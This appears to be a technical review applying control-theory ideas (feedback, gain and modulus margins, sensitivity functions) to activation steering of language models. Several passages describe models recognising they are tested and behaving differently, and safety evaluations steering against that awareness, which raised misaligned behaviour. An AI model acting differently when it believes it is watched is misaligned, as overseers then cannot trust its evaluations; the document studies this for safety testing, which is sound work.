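# Robustness margins for activation steering: how strongly a language model can be steered before it becomes fragile

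## Activation steering and the ideas from control theory needed to judge it

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists step by step to predict the next word. To steer it, a person picks a direction in the space of those lists, for example one that separates cheerful text from gloomy text, and adds a multiple of that direction, called the steering strength and written α, to the lists as the model runs. The output then shifts towards the chosen quality. The output does not visibly change if α is too small, and it becomes incoherent if α is too large. Somewhere in between, the model may also become fragile, meaning that a small change in the prompt, the model or the steering settings causes a large loss of performance or safety.

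Engineers have dealt with a similar-looking problem for about a century in control theory, the study of how to keep machines and processes on course. An amplifier or autopilot that corrects too forcefully can begin to oscillate, and engineers can often calculate how much force it will tolerate. If strong steering makes a language model fragile for reasons that control theory already describes, existing calculations could help an operator decide how strongly to steer.

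### Inside the model

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, commonly a few dozen, and each layer adds something to the vector it receives. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write out the two additions that make up a layer:

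x ← x + SelfAttn(Norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(Norm(x))

Norm rescales the vector. Self-attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. Layers only add their outputs to a running total, called the residual stream, which flows from the bottom of the stack to the top. Each layer also takes its input from this stream, so the stream holds what the model uses to choose the next token. *VIAS* (2026) explains that this is why editing the stream changes what the model does.

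An activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that activations are lists of numbers that people can't readily interpret. Steering avoids this problem because activations can be compared without being interpreted.

### Computing a steering vector

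Researchers usually compute a steering vector, v, by the difference-in-means method. They run two sets of prompts or responses through the model, one that shows the target behaviour and one that does not, and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then average the activations for each set and subtract the second average from the first to get v.

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands. Two cheerful prompts give (5, 0, 4) and (3, 2, 6), and two gloomy ones give (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). The cheerful mean is (4, 1, 5) and the gloomy mean is (1, 1, 1), so their difference is v = (3, 0, 4). The second number in v is 0 because its average is the same in both sets. Every other average difference between the sets stays in v, including unwanted ones. If the cheerful prompts also happened to be more formal, v would carry some formality too.

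The component of an activation h along v measures how far h lies in the cheerful direction. To compute it, we first divide v by its length, 5, which gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0, 0.8). We then multiply each entry of r by the matching entry of h and add the products. The result, written r·h, is 6.4 for the cheerful mean and 1.4 for the gloomy one.

Steering also requires choosing the layer and token position. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the common procedure of computing a candidate vector at every layer and position and selecting one.

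### Adding the vector or removing it

The first of the two basic interventions is addition:

h ← h + αv

Suppose a new prompt has activation h = (2, 3, 1). Its component along v is 2, close to the gloomy mean. Steering with α = 1 changes the activation to (5, 3, 5), with a component of 7, slightly past the cheerful mean. With α = 2 it becomes (8, 3, 9), with a component of 12, nearly twice what either cheerful prompt produced. The later layers then process a vector well outside the range of the activations used to compute v. A negative α steers away from the behaviour.

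The second intervention, directional ablation, removes the component along v altogether:

h ← h − r(r·h)

For the same h, ablation subtracts 2 × r and leaves (0.8, 3, −0.6), whose component along v is zero. Adding v with α = −0.4 gives the same result. The two methods give different results at the next token if its activation is (0, 2, 5), whose component along v is 4. Ablation removes all 4, while addition at the fixed α = −0.4 removes 2 and leaves 2. Ablation measures the component at each token and subtracts that amount, so in its standard form it has no strength to set.

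A value of α means little without its unit. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the vector to length one, then multiplies it by a fraction of each token's activation length. In the example, h is about 3.7 long, so a strength of 0.5 on that scale moves h by about 1.9, which corresponds to α = 0.37 on the raw scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses a third scale, on which a strength of 1.0 equals the average activation length in the model's middle layer. A "safe" α from one paper therefore can't be used in another without conversion, and even after conversion, the number of layers and token positions being steered matters.

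### Origins and present use

Activation steering took its present form in 2023 and 2024. Activation Addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the difference between the activations of two prompts and adds it at one token position, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) recounts. Contrastive Activation Addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, averages the difference over many pairs of prompts and adds the resulting vector at every token the model generates. Inference-Time Intervention, from 2023, steers individual attention heads, the parallel units within self-attention, to make the model more truthful. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues applied directional ablation to the direction associated with refusing harmful requests.

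By 2025, developers had begun to use steering when testing frontier models before release. They use it mainly to counter evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Hua reports on the Alignment Forum that Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against representations of evaluation awareness, which made the model mention being tested less often. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (ICLR 2026) demonstrates the same idea on a model trained to behave differently under evaluation. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (ICML 2026), safety evaluation pipelines increasingly include this kind of steering.

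For the June 2026 system card, Anthropic computed three vectors related to evaluation awareness and steered against each at all layers in 200 test scenarios. One vector, built from descriptions of an agent that acts differently when observed, clearly reduced talk of being tested and increased misaligned behaviour. The other two had smaller and less consistent effects. Anthropic used a strength of 0.01, at which it found negligible loss of output quality. It also tested five control vectors built from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station versus leaving it. Their effects on misaligned behaviour were comparable to or smaller than that of the strongest evaluation-awareness vector, so some of the effect of steering may come from changing the activations at all and have little to do with the vector's meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) checks for this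 by comparing each steering vector with random vectors of equal length.

Anthropic also planned to use steering on a model serving customers. The original version of the June card, quoted in Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, listed steering vectors among the methods for silently degrading Fable 5 when a classifier detected work on frontier language models. Anthropic reversed this decision within 48 hours, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The card's changelog records that a fallback to a weaker Claude model replaced the silent degradation.

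Not every safety assessment uses steering. The section on model internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, relies instead on a tool that translates activations into sentences. In November, cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card for Mythos 5.2 hardly estimates how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, the question the June steering experiment addressed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the fixed output vectors of single neurons steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods do, without requiring contrasting examples.

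### The vocabulary of control

A heated room illustrates most of the control theory terms. Suppose the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 0 °C outdoors, a heater has to deliver 2,000 watts to hold the room at 20 °C. The room is the plant, which means the system being controlled. The heat is the input, and 20 °C is the setpoint. A disturbance is anything that pushes the plant off its predicted path, such as a cold night or an error in the 100-watt figure.

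Running the heater at a fixed 2,000 watts is open-loop control, in which someone chooses the input in advance and nothing measures the result. If the outside temperature falls from 0 °C to −10 °C, the room drops from 20 °C to 10 °C. A thermostat instead uses closed-loop control, or feedback. It measures the room's temperature and delivers, say, 1,900 watts for each degree below the target. The room then settles at 19 °C when it is 0 °C outside and at 18.5 °C when it is −10 °C, a drop of half a degree instead of ten.

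The room never quite reaches 20 °C, because a controller that acts in proportion to the error does nothing when the error is zero. The remaining error is called the steady-state error. Raising the gain, here 1,900 watts per degree, shrinks it. But heat takes time to reach the sensor, so a heater with a high gain will cut out too late and overshoot repeatedly, in the worst case by more each time. Stability margins measure how much more gain or delay a loop can take before the overshoots start to grow. In some loops, suppressing disturbances at some frequencies also amplifies them at others, which is called the waterbed effect.

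| Control theory | Heated room | Steered language model |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The room | The model, in particular the layers after the intervention |
| Input | Heat | The vector αv |
| Disturbance | A cold night, a wrong heat-loss figure | An unfamiliar prompt, a layer that responds differently from the prediction |
| Setpoint | 20 °C | A target component along v, such as 6.4 in the example |
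| Open loop | A fixed heater | The same αv for every token |
| Closed loop | A thermostat | A correction computed from the current activation |

Nguyen and colleagues formalize this kind of mapping. They treat each layer as a time step and the activations of the target prompts as the setpoint. The error is the difference between those activations and the current ones. Averaged over the training prompts, the error is exactly the difference-in-means vector, and α is the gain. Under this mapping, activation addition and directional ablation are both proportional controllers, so both have the steady-state error. To address this, they add two terms that are standard in industrial controllers, one that accumulates past errors and one that responds to how fast the error is changing.

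However, the "error" in their equation relies on an average over training prompts, computed before anyone uses the steered model. On a live prompt, plain activation addition adds the same vector whatever the current activation is, so it is open loop by the definition above. Directional ablation does measure the current activation, and acts as a feedback controller with a setpoint of zero. Applying a result about feedback to a steering method therefore requires first checking which quantity, if any, the method measures while the model is running.

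### Jacobians and matrix norms

A push at one layer passes through every later layer, and a layer's Jacobian describes what that layer does to a small push. The Jacobian at a given input is a matrix with one column for each input number. The column lists how far each output number moves per unit of a tiny change in that input number. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small push gives a good approximation of the resulting change in the layer's output.

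The norm of a matrix here means the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If a layer triples small pushes along v and halves those at right angles to it, its Jacobian has norm 3. Norms give quick worst-case estimates. If each layer's Jacobian has norm 1.2, a push of length 0.1 has a length of at most 0.62 after ten layers and at most about 24 after thirty. The true figure is usually far lower, because consecutive layers seldom stretch the same direction most.

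The Jacobian describes only the effects of small pushes. In the three-number example, αv has length 5 at α = 1, which is longer than the activation it is added to, so the Jacobian at the starting point may be of little use for predicting the result. A push of one hundredth of the typical activation length, as in Anthropic's tests, is a better candidate for this analysis, although those tests push at every layer and the pushes add up.

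*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single steering vector trained to produce four different behaviours, each selectively at a different strength. Increasing α along that direction changes the effect instead of strengthening it. Hewitt found this vector with an optimiser, so its existence does not prove that difference-in-means vectors behave as erratically. Hewitt doubts that difference-in-means vectors are any more natural, but grants that some directions may be linear. Since extrapolation can fail this badly, tests at α = 1 and α = 2 are no substitute for a test at α = 4.

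### Effect, nominal performance and robustness

Discussions of steering strength often conflate the effect on the target behaviour, the performance on everything else, and the robustness of both. The first two belong to nominal performance, which is how well the steered model does under the conditions the steering was tuned for. They often move in opposite directions. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) describe this trade-off in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. If the steering strength α is too small, the intended behaviour does not appear, and if it is too large, the model's performance degrades beyond repair. They cite Stickland and colleagues' finding that large values of α can, in some cases, do about as much harm as halving the computation spent on pre-training. Damage to other behaviour can also come from the geometry of the steering vectors. *VIAS* notes that different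 values that an organisation wants its model to respect can have nearly parallel vectors, so steering along one also steers along the other.

Robustness concerns what happens when conditions change, so a test under nominal conditions cannot detect its absence. For example, a model might show the target behaviour on 80% of test prompts at α = 1 and answer 70% of a set of mathematics questions correctly. At α = 2, the figures might be 90% and 68%. If someone then rewords the prompts or compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware, the scores might fall to 77% and 69% at α = 1, but to 50% and 30% at α = 2. The stronger setting is fragile, even though the nominal test showed a larger steering effect and almost no loss of mathematical ability.

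The numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect this kind of sensitivity. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) observes that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, the probability of most tokens rises with the steering strength α, peaks and then falls. The peak's position varies with context, so a strength that is right for one prompt can be past the peak for another.

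Control engineers have faced the same gap between nominal performance and robustness. Many design methods of the 1960s and 1970s optimised a controller for one exact model of the plant, and some of the resulting controllers tolerated very little error in that model. Robust control developed in response from the late 1970s onwards. Engineers using it state how uncertain they are about the plant, then seek guarantees that hold for every plant within that uncertainty.

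Whether those methods can explain fragile steering depends on whether feedback causes the fragility. In a linear system, an input fixed in advance cannot cause instability, however strong it is; too much gain causes instability only in a feedback loop. A language model is far from linear, so strong steering can move its activations into a region where the layers respond differently. That kind of fragility needs no feedback, and a stability margin would not measure it. However, a model does have a feedback loop when it generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

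## Describing the steered model as a control system

A control engineer first identifies the parts of the system, which include the input, disturbance, state, measurement and clock. The state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what happens next. The measurement is what the controller can observe, and the clock defines one time step. Unlike a heated room, which has only one sensible clock, a language model has at least two, and a feedback loop that exists on one clock can be absent on another.

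*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines these parts for any generative model. In its language model experiments, one step is a turn of dialogue, the input is the user's prompt, and the measurement is, for instance, a classifier's score for how formal the reply is. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys other attempts to treat a language model as a dynamic system. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model sets goals for a faster controller that runs a robot or a power grid. Stability results for these systems concern the robot or grid, so they do not help to choose a steering strength.

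Steering research mostly uses layers or tokens as the clock:

| | Layer clock | Token clock |
|---|---|---|
| One step | One layer | One generated token |
| Number of steps | A few dozen, each with different weights | Up to many thousands, all with the same weights |
| State | The current token's activation | The text so far and the stored attention values |
| Input | The vector added at that layer | The vectors added while the model computes that token |
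| Disturbance | Error in the predicted response of a layer | Random choice of tokens, new text from a user |
| Measurement | The component along v at that layer | The component along v at that token, or a score for the text |

Most methods measure the component along v because this takes very little computation. The component is only a proxy for behaviour, so a guarantee about it does not extend to the text. A controller can hold the component exactly at its setpoint while the text drifts off topic.

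### Layers as time steps

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, write one step on the layer clock as

h(k+1) = f_k(h(k)) + u(k)

where f_k is everything that layer k does and u(k) is the vector that the operator adds. They track and steer only the last token. Replacing each f_k with its Jacobian gives what control theory calls a linear time-varying system, in which every step multiplies the state by a matrix, but by a different matrix each time. The frequency methods behind gain margins assume the same matrix at every step, so they do not carry over to this clock without further argument.

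The chain also runs only once per token. Layer 20 never passes anything back to layer 10, so a single pass has no feedback unless a controller measures the activation during the pass.

"Disturbance" means different things in different papers. For Nguyen and colleagues, who proposed PID Steering, it comes from how far each training prompt's Jacobian and error differ from the average. For Skifstad and colleagues, it is mainly the error of the linear approximation. A bound on one does not bound the other, and neither bound covers prompts unlike those the designers sampled. Someone judging a claimed guarantee should therefore check what its disturbance term includes.

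### Tokens as time steps

The model takes each chosen token back as input. It also stores two vectors for each token at every layer, called the key and the value, which self-attention uses when processing later tokens. Steering can change which token is chosen, and even when it doesn't, it changes the stored vectors in the layers above the intervention. Both changes affect later steps, so switching steering off halfway through a reply does not return the model to its unsteered state.

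Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, reduce this loop to one equation:

s(t+1) = φ s(t) + (1 − φ) b + g m(t) + η(t)

Here s(t) is the component along the steering direction at token t, measured in standard deviations, and b is the level it tends toward without steering. The gate m(t) is 1 if the operator steers token t and 0 otherwise. Steering one token raises the next token's component by g, and η(t) is a random fluctuation. The persistence φ is the share of the component that carries over from one token to the next.

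If the operator steers every token, s settles on average at b + g/(1 − φ). Suppose g is 0.2. The eventual shift is 0.4 with φ = 0.5 and 4 with φ = 0.95, so the same push per token has ten times the effect. The larger shift also takes longer to appear, reaching 40% of its final size after ten tokens and 99% after a hundred, so a test on short replies would miss most of it. These figures are invented, but they show how the loop can magnify steering even when nobody has added a controller.

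If φ were 1 or above, the shift would grow without limit. Eshraghi and colleagues assume that φ is below 1, which means the model's own loop is stable, and then work out which controllers keep it stable.

### What each method measures

Of the interventions in this table, the first two are open loop and the rest are closed loop.

| Intervention | What it measures while the model runs | What it does |
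|---|---|---|
| Constant addition | Nothing | Adds the same vector every time |
| Decaying schedule | Nothing | Adds a vector that shrinks as the reply grows |
| Directional ablation | The component along v | Removes all of it in the same step |
| Clamping | The component, or one neuron's value | Replaces it with a fixed value in the same step |
| Threshold gating | The component along v | Adds a fixed vector if the component is low |
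| Setpoint tracking over layers | The error at each layer | Adds a vector in proportion to the error |
| Setpoint tracking over tokens | The error at each token and its recent average | Makes steering more likely when the error is large |

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes the decaying schedule for multi-step reasoning. The steering strength changes only with the token count, so it does not respond to what the model is doing.

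Ablation and clamping correct the current activation immediately, so they avoid the delay that makes a thermostat overshoot. LiSeCo, which moves activations into an allowed region, does the same. If a correction removes a fraction K of a component, 1 − K remains. The component is zero at K = 1, flips sign but stays smaller than it was for K between 1 and 2, and exceeds its original size only when K is above 2. This leaves a lot of room for error in K, but only for the component at the moment of correction, since later layers can write the same information back into the residual stream.

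Activation-LQR, a method from Skifstad and colleagues, tracks a setpoint over layers. At each layer it adds (β* − v·h) K v, where v is a unit vector, β* is the target value of v·h, and K is a matrix of gains. CLABS, a method from Eshraghi and colleagues, tracks a setpoint over tokens. It computes a probability from the current error and a fading average of past errors, then steers the token with that probability. The average lets CLABS distinguish a reply that has drifted for some time from one with a single stray token.

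Whether a method counts as closed loop can depend on which quantity is considered. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steer a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They call an earlier method, which set chosen neurons to a constant, open loop because the constant does not depend on what the robot arm does, such as how high it is. However, the loop is closed for the neurons' own values, which are perfectly controlled because the method sets them to the constant whatever they held before.

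Babu and colleagues' controller measures the quantity of interest, such as the height of the arm, at every time step and adjusts the neurons according to the error. The unsteered robot completed 71.37% of its tasks. With the feedback controller, the success rate stayed close to that figure, while strong constant steering reduced it to as little as 1.8%. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of feedback. Babu and colleagues capped the controller's output because stronger interventions had harmed performance, so part of the gap may come from weaker steering.

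Eshraghi and colleagues made a better-matched comparison on text, holding the vector, the strength and the share of steered tokens equal. They steered Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, away from toxic language on half of its tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 30.2 when the steered tokens were chosen at random, 24.5 when they were those with the lowest current component, and 23.9 with CLABS. Measuring the activation accounts for nearly all of the improvement over random selection. The further gain from using past errors is smaller than the spread between runs.

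### Is PID Steering closed loop?

Nguyen and colleagues describe PID Steering as a "closed-loop design", but Skifstad and colleagues say it is in effect open loop because it computes its control signals offline. Eshraghi and colleagues also describe it as feedback control and add that the integral term accumulates past errors across layers, not across tokens.

The way PID Steering builds its vectors mostly settles the matter. The vector for layer k is

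u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

where r(k) is the difference-in-means vector at layer k and the three K's are gains. In the sequential version, the designer takes the training prompts that lack the target behaviour and steers them at the earlier layers before measuring r(k). If steering at layer 9 moved the average too far, r(10) registers that and the vector for layer 10 compensates. This is real feedback on the layer clock, but it takes place during construction and acts on an average. In the non-sequential version, the designer measures every r(k) on the unsteered model, so even construction involves no feedback.

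Once the steering vectors have been constructed, plain addition applies the same stored vectors to every prompt. In engineering terms, this amounts to running a controller on a simulation, recording the control inputs and replaying them on the real machine. Replay works well if the machine behaves like the simulation, but it can't correct errors that arise when the machine behaves differently.

With the target component of 6.4 from the earlier example, a training average of 1.4 and a gain of one half, the error is 5, so the stored vector adds 2.5. A prompt with a component of 4 ends at 6.5, which happens to be close to the target, but a prompt with a component of 6 ends at 8.5, well past it. A live controller with the same gain would bring these prompts to 5.2 and 6.2. It leaves a steady-state error, as proportional control does, but it does not push a prompt already close to the target far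 beyond it.

Skifstad and colleagues are therefore right about PID Steering with plain addition. Their objection holds even though Activation-LQR also computes its gains offline, because Activation-LQR measures the error on the live prompt. Nguyen and colleagues also allow their vectors to serve as directions for ablation, which depends on the live activation, but the accumulated and differenced errors still come from the training prompts. Mean-AcT, an earlier method that Nguyen and colleagues class as a proportional controller, also builds its vectors layer by layer and then adds them unchanged, so it is open loop on a live prompt, like activation addition.

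Their stability theorems hold for the average error over the training pairs, so they don't guarantee that PID Steering is stable on a particular prompt. It is less clear how much live measurement matters in practice. Skifstad and colleagues also built a PID controller that measures the live error. On Qwen-2.5-14B it cut toxic replies to 0.60%, compared with 3.52% for the offline version, but on two smaller models the two versions were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. The controllers also used different targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

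### What "stable" can mean over a few dozen layers

Control textbooks call a system stable if its deviations stay bounded or die away as time goes to infinity. A model with 32 layers has only 32 steps, and the product of 32 finite Jacobians is finite, so the chain cannot diverge in this sense, however badly it behaves.

Amplification over a fixed number of steps is a more useful measure here than textbook stability. It is the largest factor by which the layers between the intervention and the output can stretch a small push. The two measures can lead to different conclusions in both directions. If each layer stretches a push by a factor of 1.05, an endless chain of layers would be unstable, but after 32 layers the push has grown only 4.8 times, which may be tolerable. If instead ten layers stretch the push by a factor of 1.3 each and every later layer shrinks it by a tenth, an endless chain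 would be stable, but in a model that ends two layers after the stretching stops, the push reaches the output at 11 times its original size. The error bound for Activation-LQR takes this finite form, summing the contributions of a limited number of layers.

Steady-state error has a similar problem, since a model may have too few layers for the error to settle. If the error shrinks by 5% per layer, 19% of it remains after 32 layers and about 0.05% after 150. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrate the steady-state error on a small pretrained model and on a randomly initialised network with 150 layers. The deeper network has enough layers for the error to level off, but few language models are that deep. The error also settles only if the layers respond more and more alike with depth, which nothing in the architecture ensures.

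The textbook meaning fits better on the token clock, because replies can run to thousands of steps through the same network. Even there, the numbers do not grow without limit, because the model rescales its activations at every layer and draws its output from a fixed vocabulary. Instability would appear as text that drifts or repeats itself. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered every token in the test described above, perplexity rose from 23.0 to 41.2 and their measure of repeated phrases rose from 0.01 to 0.09. Their stability result for CLABS holds for the linear equation while the steering probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. It does not cover this kind of failure, and they state that it is not a worst-case guarantee for real text generation.

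### Whether the input can reach the target

Before choosing a steering strength, an operator would like to know whether any strength works. In control theory, an output is reachable from a given starting point if some sequence of inputs produces it. A system is controllable over a set of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting point. In *Taming AI Bots* (2023), Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues adapted this idea to language models by counting time in tokens. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt leads to it almost surely within a limited number of tokens. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) proves a bound on the outputs that a prompt can reach through one self-attention layer and calculates that bound from the layer's weight matrices.

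Cheng and colleagues replaced such proofs with sampling, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. They divide the possible outputs into N bins and draw random inputs. To get at least one output in every bin that has probability p or more, with confidence 1 − δ, they need at least log(δ/N)/log(1 − p) samples, and never fewer than N. For ten bins, p = 0.05 and 95% confidence, they need 104 samples.

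They then asked three small models for stories of a given formality and, after every turn, told each model the requested and the measured formality. Without worked examples in the prompt, none could reach the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could do so from at least 90% of starting points, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Feedback at every turn was not enough to make the dialogue settle, and several replies strongly overshot the target. Larger Qwen models did better, but even the 14-billion-parameter model missed by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random answers would miss by 0.33.

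These experiments used prompts as the input, so they do not show which outputs a steering vector can produce. The sampling method would also work for steering, with values of α in place of prompts. However, it would establish only that some value of α produces the target, not whether a slightly different value ruins the reply.

### Recovery while steering continues

Models that correct themselves under steering are the clearest evidence that the token loop acts as feedback. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 "explain how" questions while steering every generated token towards an unrelated topic. They took most of the steering vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many directions, often with recognisable meanings. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was steered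 towards body positions and answered a question about probability by discussing standing and sitting. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, this time mostly on topic.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of replies, and the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. Without steering, no restart occurred in 7,892 trials. The count includes only restarts stated in the reply, so it would miss any unstated recovery. The large model also differs from the others in design and training, so its size may not explain its higher rate.

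Two further experiments separate the paths through which the model could correct itself. McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic openings into an unsteered model, which removed the ongoing steering and any trace of it in the stored keys and values. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% for the steered model. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and continued steering makes corrections rarer and less successful.

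The second experiment tested what keeps the reply on topic after a restart. Steered continuations with no prefix scored 8.7 for relevance. A prefix of ordinary on-topic text of matched length raised the score to 30.4, while the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. On-topic text in the context therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

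This loop works against any steering whose effects are recognizably out of place in the model's own text, even if the operator wants the steering. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the share of replies with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, so a steering strength tested under one system prompt may have a different effect under another. Recovery was most frequent slightly below the strength at which first attempts scored 30 out of 100. With stronger steering, the replies degenerated into repetition and recoveries became rarer.

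## Calculating stability margins and finding their counterpart in steering

An operator seldom knows exactly how strongly a model will respond to steering. A stability margin describes how large an error in the predicted response a feedback loop can tolerate before becoming unstable, so the calculations apply only to steering that forms a feedback loop.

### A loop that corrects once per token

The smallest useful example is a controller that measures one feature of the text and corrects it once per token:

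x(t+1) = x(t) + g(b − x(t)) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the level of the feature at token t, for instance the component along v. The letter b now stands for the target level, and w(t) is a disturbance. Without correction or disturbance, the feature keeps its level, which corresponds to a persistence φ of 1 in the equation from Eshraghi and colleagues.

The gain g is the share of the error that one correction removes. It equals the amount of steering the controller applies per unit of error multiplied by the distance the model moves per unit of steering. The operator chooses the first factor but can only estimate the second. The values of g in this example are illustrative and do not come from any language model.

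Suppose the feature starts at 1.4 and the target is 6.4, so the error is 5. With g = 0.5, the feature moves to 3.9, then 5.15, then 5.78. With g = 1, it reaches the target in one token. With g = 1.8, it overshoots to 10.4, falls back to 3.2, rises to 8.96 and takes many tokens to settle. As with imperfect ablation, each correction multiplies the error by 1 − g, so the error shrinks toward zero if g is between 0 and 2.

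The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can grow before the loop becomes unstable. In this loop it is 2/g, which gives 4, 2 and 1.11 for g = 0.5, 1 and 1.8. If the model responds twice as strongly as the operator estimated, the true gain is 2g. The loop designed with g = 0.5 then reaches its target in one token, faster than planned. The one with g = 1 swings between 1.4 and 11.4 forever, and the one with g = 1.8 goes to 19.4, then −27.4, then 94.3. In a real model, the text would probably become useless long before the values got that large.

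### Loop gain and the sensitivity function

To find out what a loop does to disturbances, engineers follow a signal once around it. The loop gain, written L, describes how the signal has changed when it comes back. The answer depends on how fast the signal varies, so L is a function of frequency. At each frequency it is a complex number, whose size gives the amplification and whose angle gives the lag. For the token loop,

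L = g/(z − 1)

where z encodes the frequency. A constant signal has z = 1, a signal that changes sign at every token has z = −1, and the frequencies in between lie on the circle of radius 1 that joins them.

The sensitivity function compares the loop with the same system without feedback. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, define it as S = 1/(1 + L), which here becomes

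S = (z − 1)/(z − 1 + g)

Feedback shrinks a disturbance at frequencies where |S| is below 1 and amplifies it where |S| is above 1. A disturbance that takes 100 tokens to complete a cycle shrinks to 13% of its uncorrected effect with g = 0.5 and to 3% with g = 1.8, which is why a high gain is desirable. But feedback amplifies a disturbance that changes sign at every token, because each correction arrives just as the disturbance reverses and so adds to it. At that frequency |S| reaches its peak of 2/(2 − g), which is 1.33, 2 and 10 for g = 0.5, 1 and 1.8. This trade-off between slow and fast disturbances follows from Bode's integral, whose discrete-time form Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) derive in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*.

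The loop is on the edge of instability if L equals −1 at some frequency. A signal at that frequency returns at full size and in step with itself, so it never dies out. The modulus margin is the smallest distance between L and −1 over all frequencies. Since S is 1/(1 + L), this distance equals 1 divided by the peak of S, which gives 0.75, 0.5 and 0.1.

| | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
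| Error left after one token | 50% | 0% | −80% |
| Gain margin | 4 | 2 | 1.11 |
| Phase margin | 76° | 60° | 26° |
| Delay that destabilises the loop | 2.6 tokens | 1 token | 0.2 tokens |
| Peak of S | 1.33 | 2 | 10 |
| Modulus margin | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| If the model responds twice as strongly | Reaches the target in one token | Swings forever | Swings grow 2.6-fold per token |

The phase margin is the extra lag the loop tolerates, in degrees of a cycle. Dividing it by the frequency at which L has size 1 converts it to a delay. Steering controllers can easily pick up delays. If a classifier needs a few words before it can score the text, the controller corrects an error the model made several tokens ago. With g = 1, a delay of one token is enough to keep the feature swinging, even if the operator estimated the response perfectly.

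Common rules of thumb, such as those in Technion's *Introduction to Control (00340040) lecture no. 10*, are a gain margin of 6 to 12 decibels (a factor of about 2 to 4) and a phase margin of 45° to 60°. Designers also commonly limit the peak of S to between 1.3 and 2. The token loop meets these rules at g = 0.5, only just meets them at g = 1 and fails all of them at g = 1.8.

### When several things change at once

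The gain margin applies when only the gain changes, and the phase margin when only the lag changes. The token loop with g = 0.5 would remain stable if either the model responded almost four times as strongly as estimated or the measurement arrived two tokens late. But if the model responds twice as strongly and the measurement is one token late, the loop is on the edge of instability, even though each change is well within its own margin. The error then repeats the sequence 5, 5, 0, −5, −5, 0.

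Seiler and colleagues analyse a loop in which the difference is larger. It tolerates a 3.6-fold increase in gain or an extra lag of 29°, but a 23% increase in gain combined with a lag of 23° destabilises it. They also construct a loop with a gain margin of 2.1 and a phase margin of 45° whose L passes very close to −1. Such loops were rare when engineers designed simple controllers by hand. Seiler and colleagues warn that automated design can produce them, since an optimiser may improve both classical margins while making the loop more sensitive to combined changes. The modulus margin is small for these loops because it measures the shortest distance from L to −1 in any direction.

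The token loop is too simple to show why the modulus margin is needed. Its L comes closest to −1 at the frequency that determines the gain margin, so either margin can be calculated from the other.

The same problem arises when an operator steers several features at once. *VIAS* noted that the vectors for different values can be nearly parallel. Suppose two vectors of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so a push along one moves the component along the other 0.8 times as much. Each component has its own controller with g = 1, and each controller has a gain margin of 2 when tested alone. When both run and both components are too low by the same amount, each component receives its own correction plus 0.8 of the other, so the effective gain is 1.8 and the gain margin falls to 1.11. Seiler and colleagues caution that checking one loop at a time can be overly optimistic for this reason.

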